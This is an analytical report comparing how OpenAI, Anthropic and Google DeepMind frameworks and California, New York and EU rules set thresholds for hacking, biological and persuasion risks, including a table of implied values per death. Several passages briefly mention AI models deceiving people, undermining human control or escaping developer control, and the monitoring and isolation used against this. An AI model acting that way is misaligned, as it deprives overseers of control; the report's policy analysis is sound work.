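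OpenAI based the marks for three of the four Critical biology tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change them. Even if the marks are right, a Critical rating in hacking shows only that AI reached the Critical threshold there sooner than in biology. The two thresholds may differ in how hard they are to reach and how much harm could follow.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the halt that followed, a two-week pause in one stage of training for its latest models. The pause was also a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used software tools. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and released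 it on 3 September. By then, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its files and added an alignment test that models must pass before staff can use them.

Anthropic's formal policy has given biology more prominence than hacking. The version in force in mid-2025 had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but listed hacking only as an ability to investigate. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on published risk reports and sets rules for outside experts to review them.

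Anthropic has given hacking more weight in its release decisions than it did in its formal thresholds. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of concerns about hacking, but only added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when the concern was biology.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for hacking, AI research, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends stronger protection against theft for models that could automate AI research than for models that could help with hacking or biological weapons. Someone who stole an automated AI researcher could use it to develop other dangerous abilities.

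### Where do persuasion and strategy fit?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's original 2023 policy tracked it and reserved the Critical rating for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months later.

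OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. Propaganda usually works gradually and leaves time to respond, so it may not meet the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other measures against harmful persuasion, including rules for how models should behave, limits on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

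Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, and got a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research topic. The criticism is strongest for seizures of power, because a coup that depended on persuading soldiers and officials could happen quickly and might be impossible to reverse.

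None of the three companies has a threshold for strategic reasoning as a whole, but their precautions against AI systems that act on their own cover parts of it. OpenAI studies whether a model could carry out a long series of actions without human direction, including by deceiving people. Google DeepMind looks for the reasoning a model would need to undermine human control.

The details of these policies deserve only limited weight. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use for each criterion would have scored 54%.

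All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside their existing lists. A policy built around hacking and biology could therefore miss a third danger for years, so a danger's absence from the list is weak evidence that it is small. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, which had helped develop the standard they used. Several companies have rewritten their policies since the study.

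### Which harms do the laws cover?

Three sets of rules now refer to these company policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own policy. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act.

California's law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, even if a person does everything else, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has escaped its developer's or user's control.

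California's law might not cover an attack in which a criminal gang used AI to write a worm but released it without AI, even if the attack cost $10 billion. But it would clearly cover a person who killed 60 people with a biological weapon that an AI model had helped to create. In practice, the law therefore gives priority to biology when people misuse AI, and treats hacking mainly as a danger from AI that acts on its own.

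The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, made a similar distinction. It set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European code names four risks that every company has to assess: hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for these risks and leaves companies to define their own levels of danger. It does set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious breach of its own cybersecurity and ten for a death. These deadlines are ordered by urgency, because a blackout or a stolen model may need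 an immediate response from the authorities.

The code has also brought persuasion back into OpenAI's formal policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers all four of the European risks. It describes three levels of ability for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It describes no levels for manipulation and calls the company's approach to it "exploratory". OpenAI expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand, since many manipulation risks come from organised influence campaigns.

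### What is a death worth in each threshold?

A threshold that can be met by either deaths or dollars has an implied exchange rate between them. Dividing the dollars by the deaths gives the rate:

implied value of one life = money threshold ÷ death threshold

Dividing the Delphi study's $100 billion by its 1 million deaths gives $100,000 per death. Righetti's bioterrorism model uses $8.75 million, nearly 90 times as much.

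| Threshold | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

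The last figure is approximate because OpenAI gives no exact numbers. For example, $200 billion divided by 2,000 people is $100 million each, while the same amount divided by 8,000 people is $25 million each. OpenAI's newer governance framework uses the Californian amounts but mentions only deaths, which works out to $20 million per death.

The largest value is about a thousand times the smallest, and the value used affects which disasters count. In the table below, $10 billion is roughly what NotPetya cost, and $150 billion is Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit for the damage from a worm today. The smaller epidemic only just meets Righetti's definition, and the larger one is his average.

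| Event | Delphi study | California | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, $10 billion, no deaths | No | Yes, if AI acted without oversight | No |
| Worm, $150 billion, no deaths | Yes | Yes, if AI acted without oversight | Probably not |
| Epidemic, 10,000 deaths | No | Yes, if AI gave expert-level help | Yes |
| Epidemic, 2.5 million deaths | Yes | Yes, if AI gave expert-level help | Yes |

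The two middle rows show how a definition can decide the ranking. By the Delphi definition, the larger worm is a catastrophe and the smaller epidemic isn't. By OpenAI's, the epidemic is severe and the worm probably isn't. (The Californian column assumes that the law would treat a worm's damage to computers and data as property damage.)

An epidemic could also meet the Delphi threshold through its economic cost. At Righetti's estimate of $570,000 in lost output per death, about 175,000 deaths would reach $100 billion. That is easier than killing a million people, but a computer worm could reach the same threshold without killing anyone.

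Even within the Delphi scale, the ratio of dollars to people harmed varies between levels. The upper limits of the "substantial" level are 99 casualties and $100 million, or about $1 million per person. Those of the next level, "severe", are a million deaths and $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The catastrophic level also started at $10 billion until Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, partly because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap between the two levels, so a $50 billion loss fits neither.

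Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad, and neither they nor the lawmakers were trying to put a monetary value on a life. A lawmaker may have good reason to set a low money threshold, for example to make companies investigate an expensive cyberattack before a worse one happens. But a low money threshold also makes costly attacks look more catastrophic, which is a problem when someone uses the resulting probabilities to compare hacking with biology.

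If the Delphi definition used Righetti's value of a life and kept its $100 billion threshold, the matching number of deaths would fall from a million to about 11,400, and far more epidemics would count. If it kept the threshold of a million deaths instead, the matching loss would rise to $8.75 trillion, nearly 60 times the most that Halstead and Righetti think a worm could cost today.
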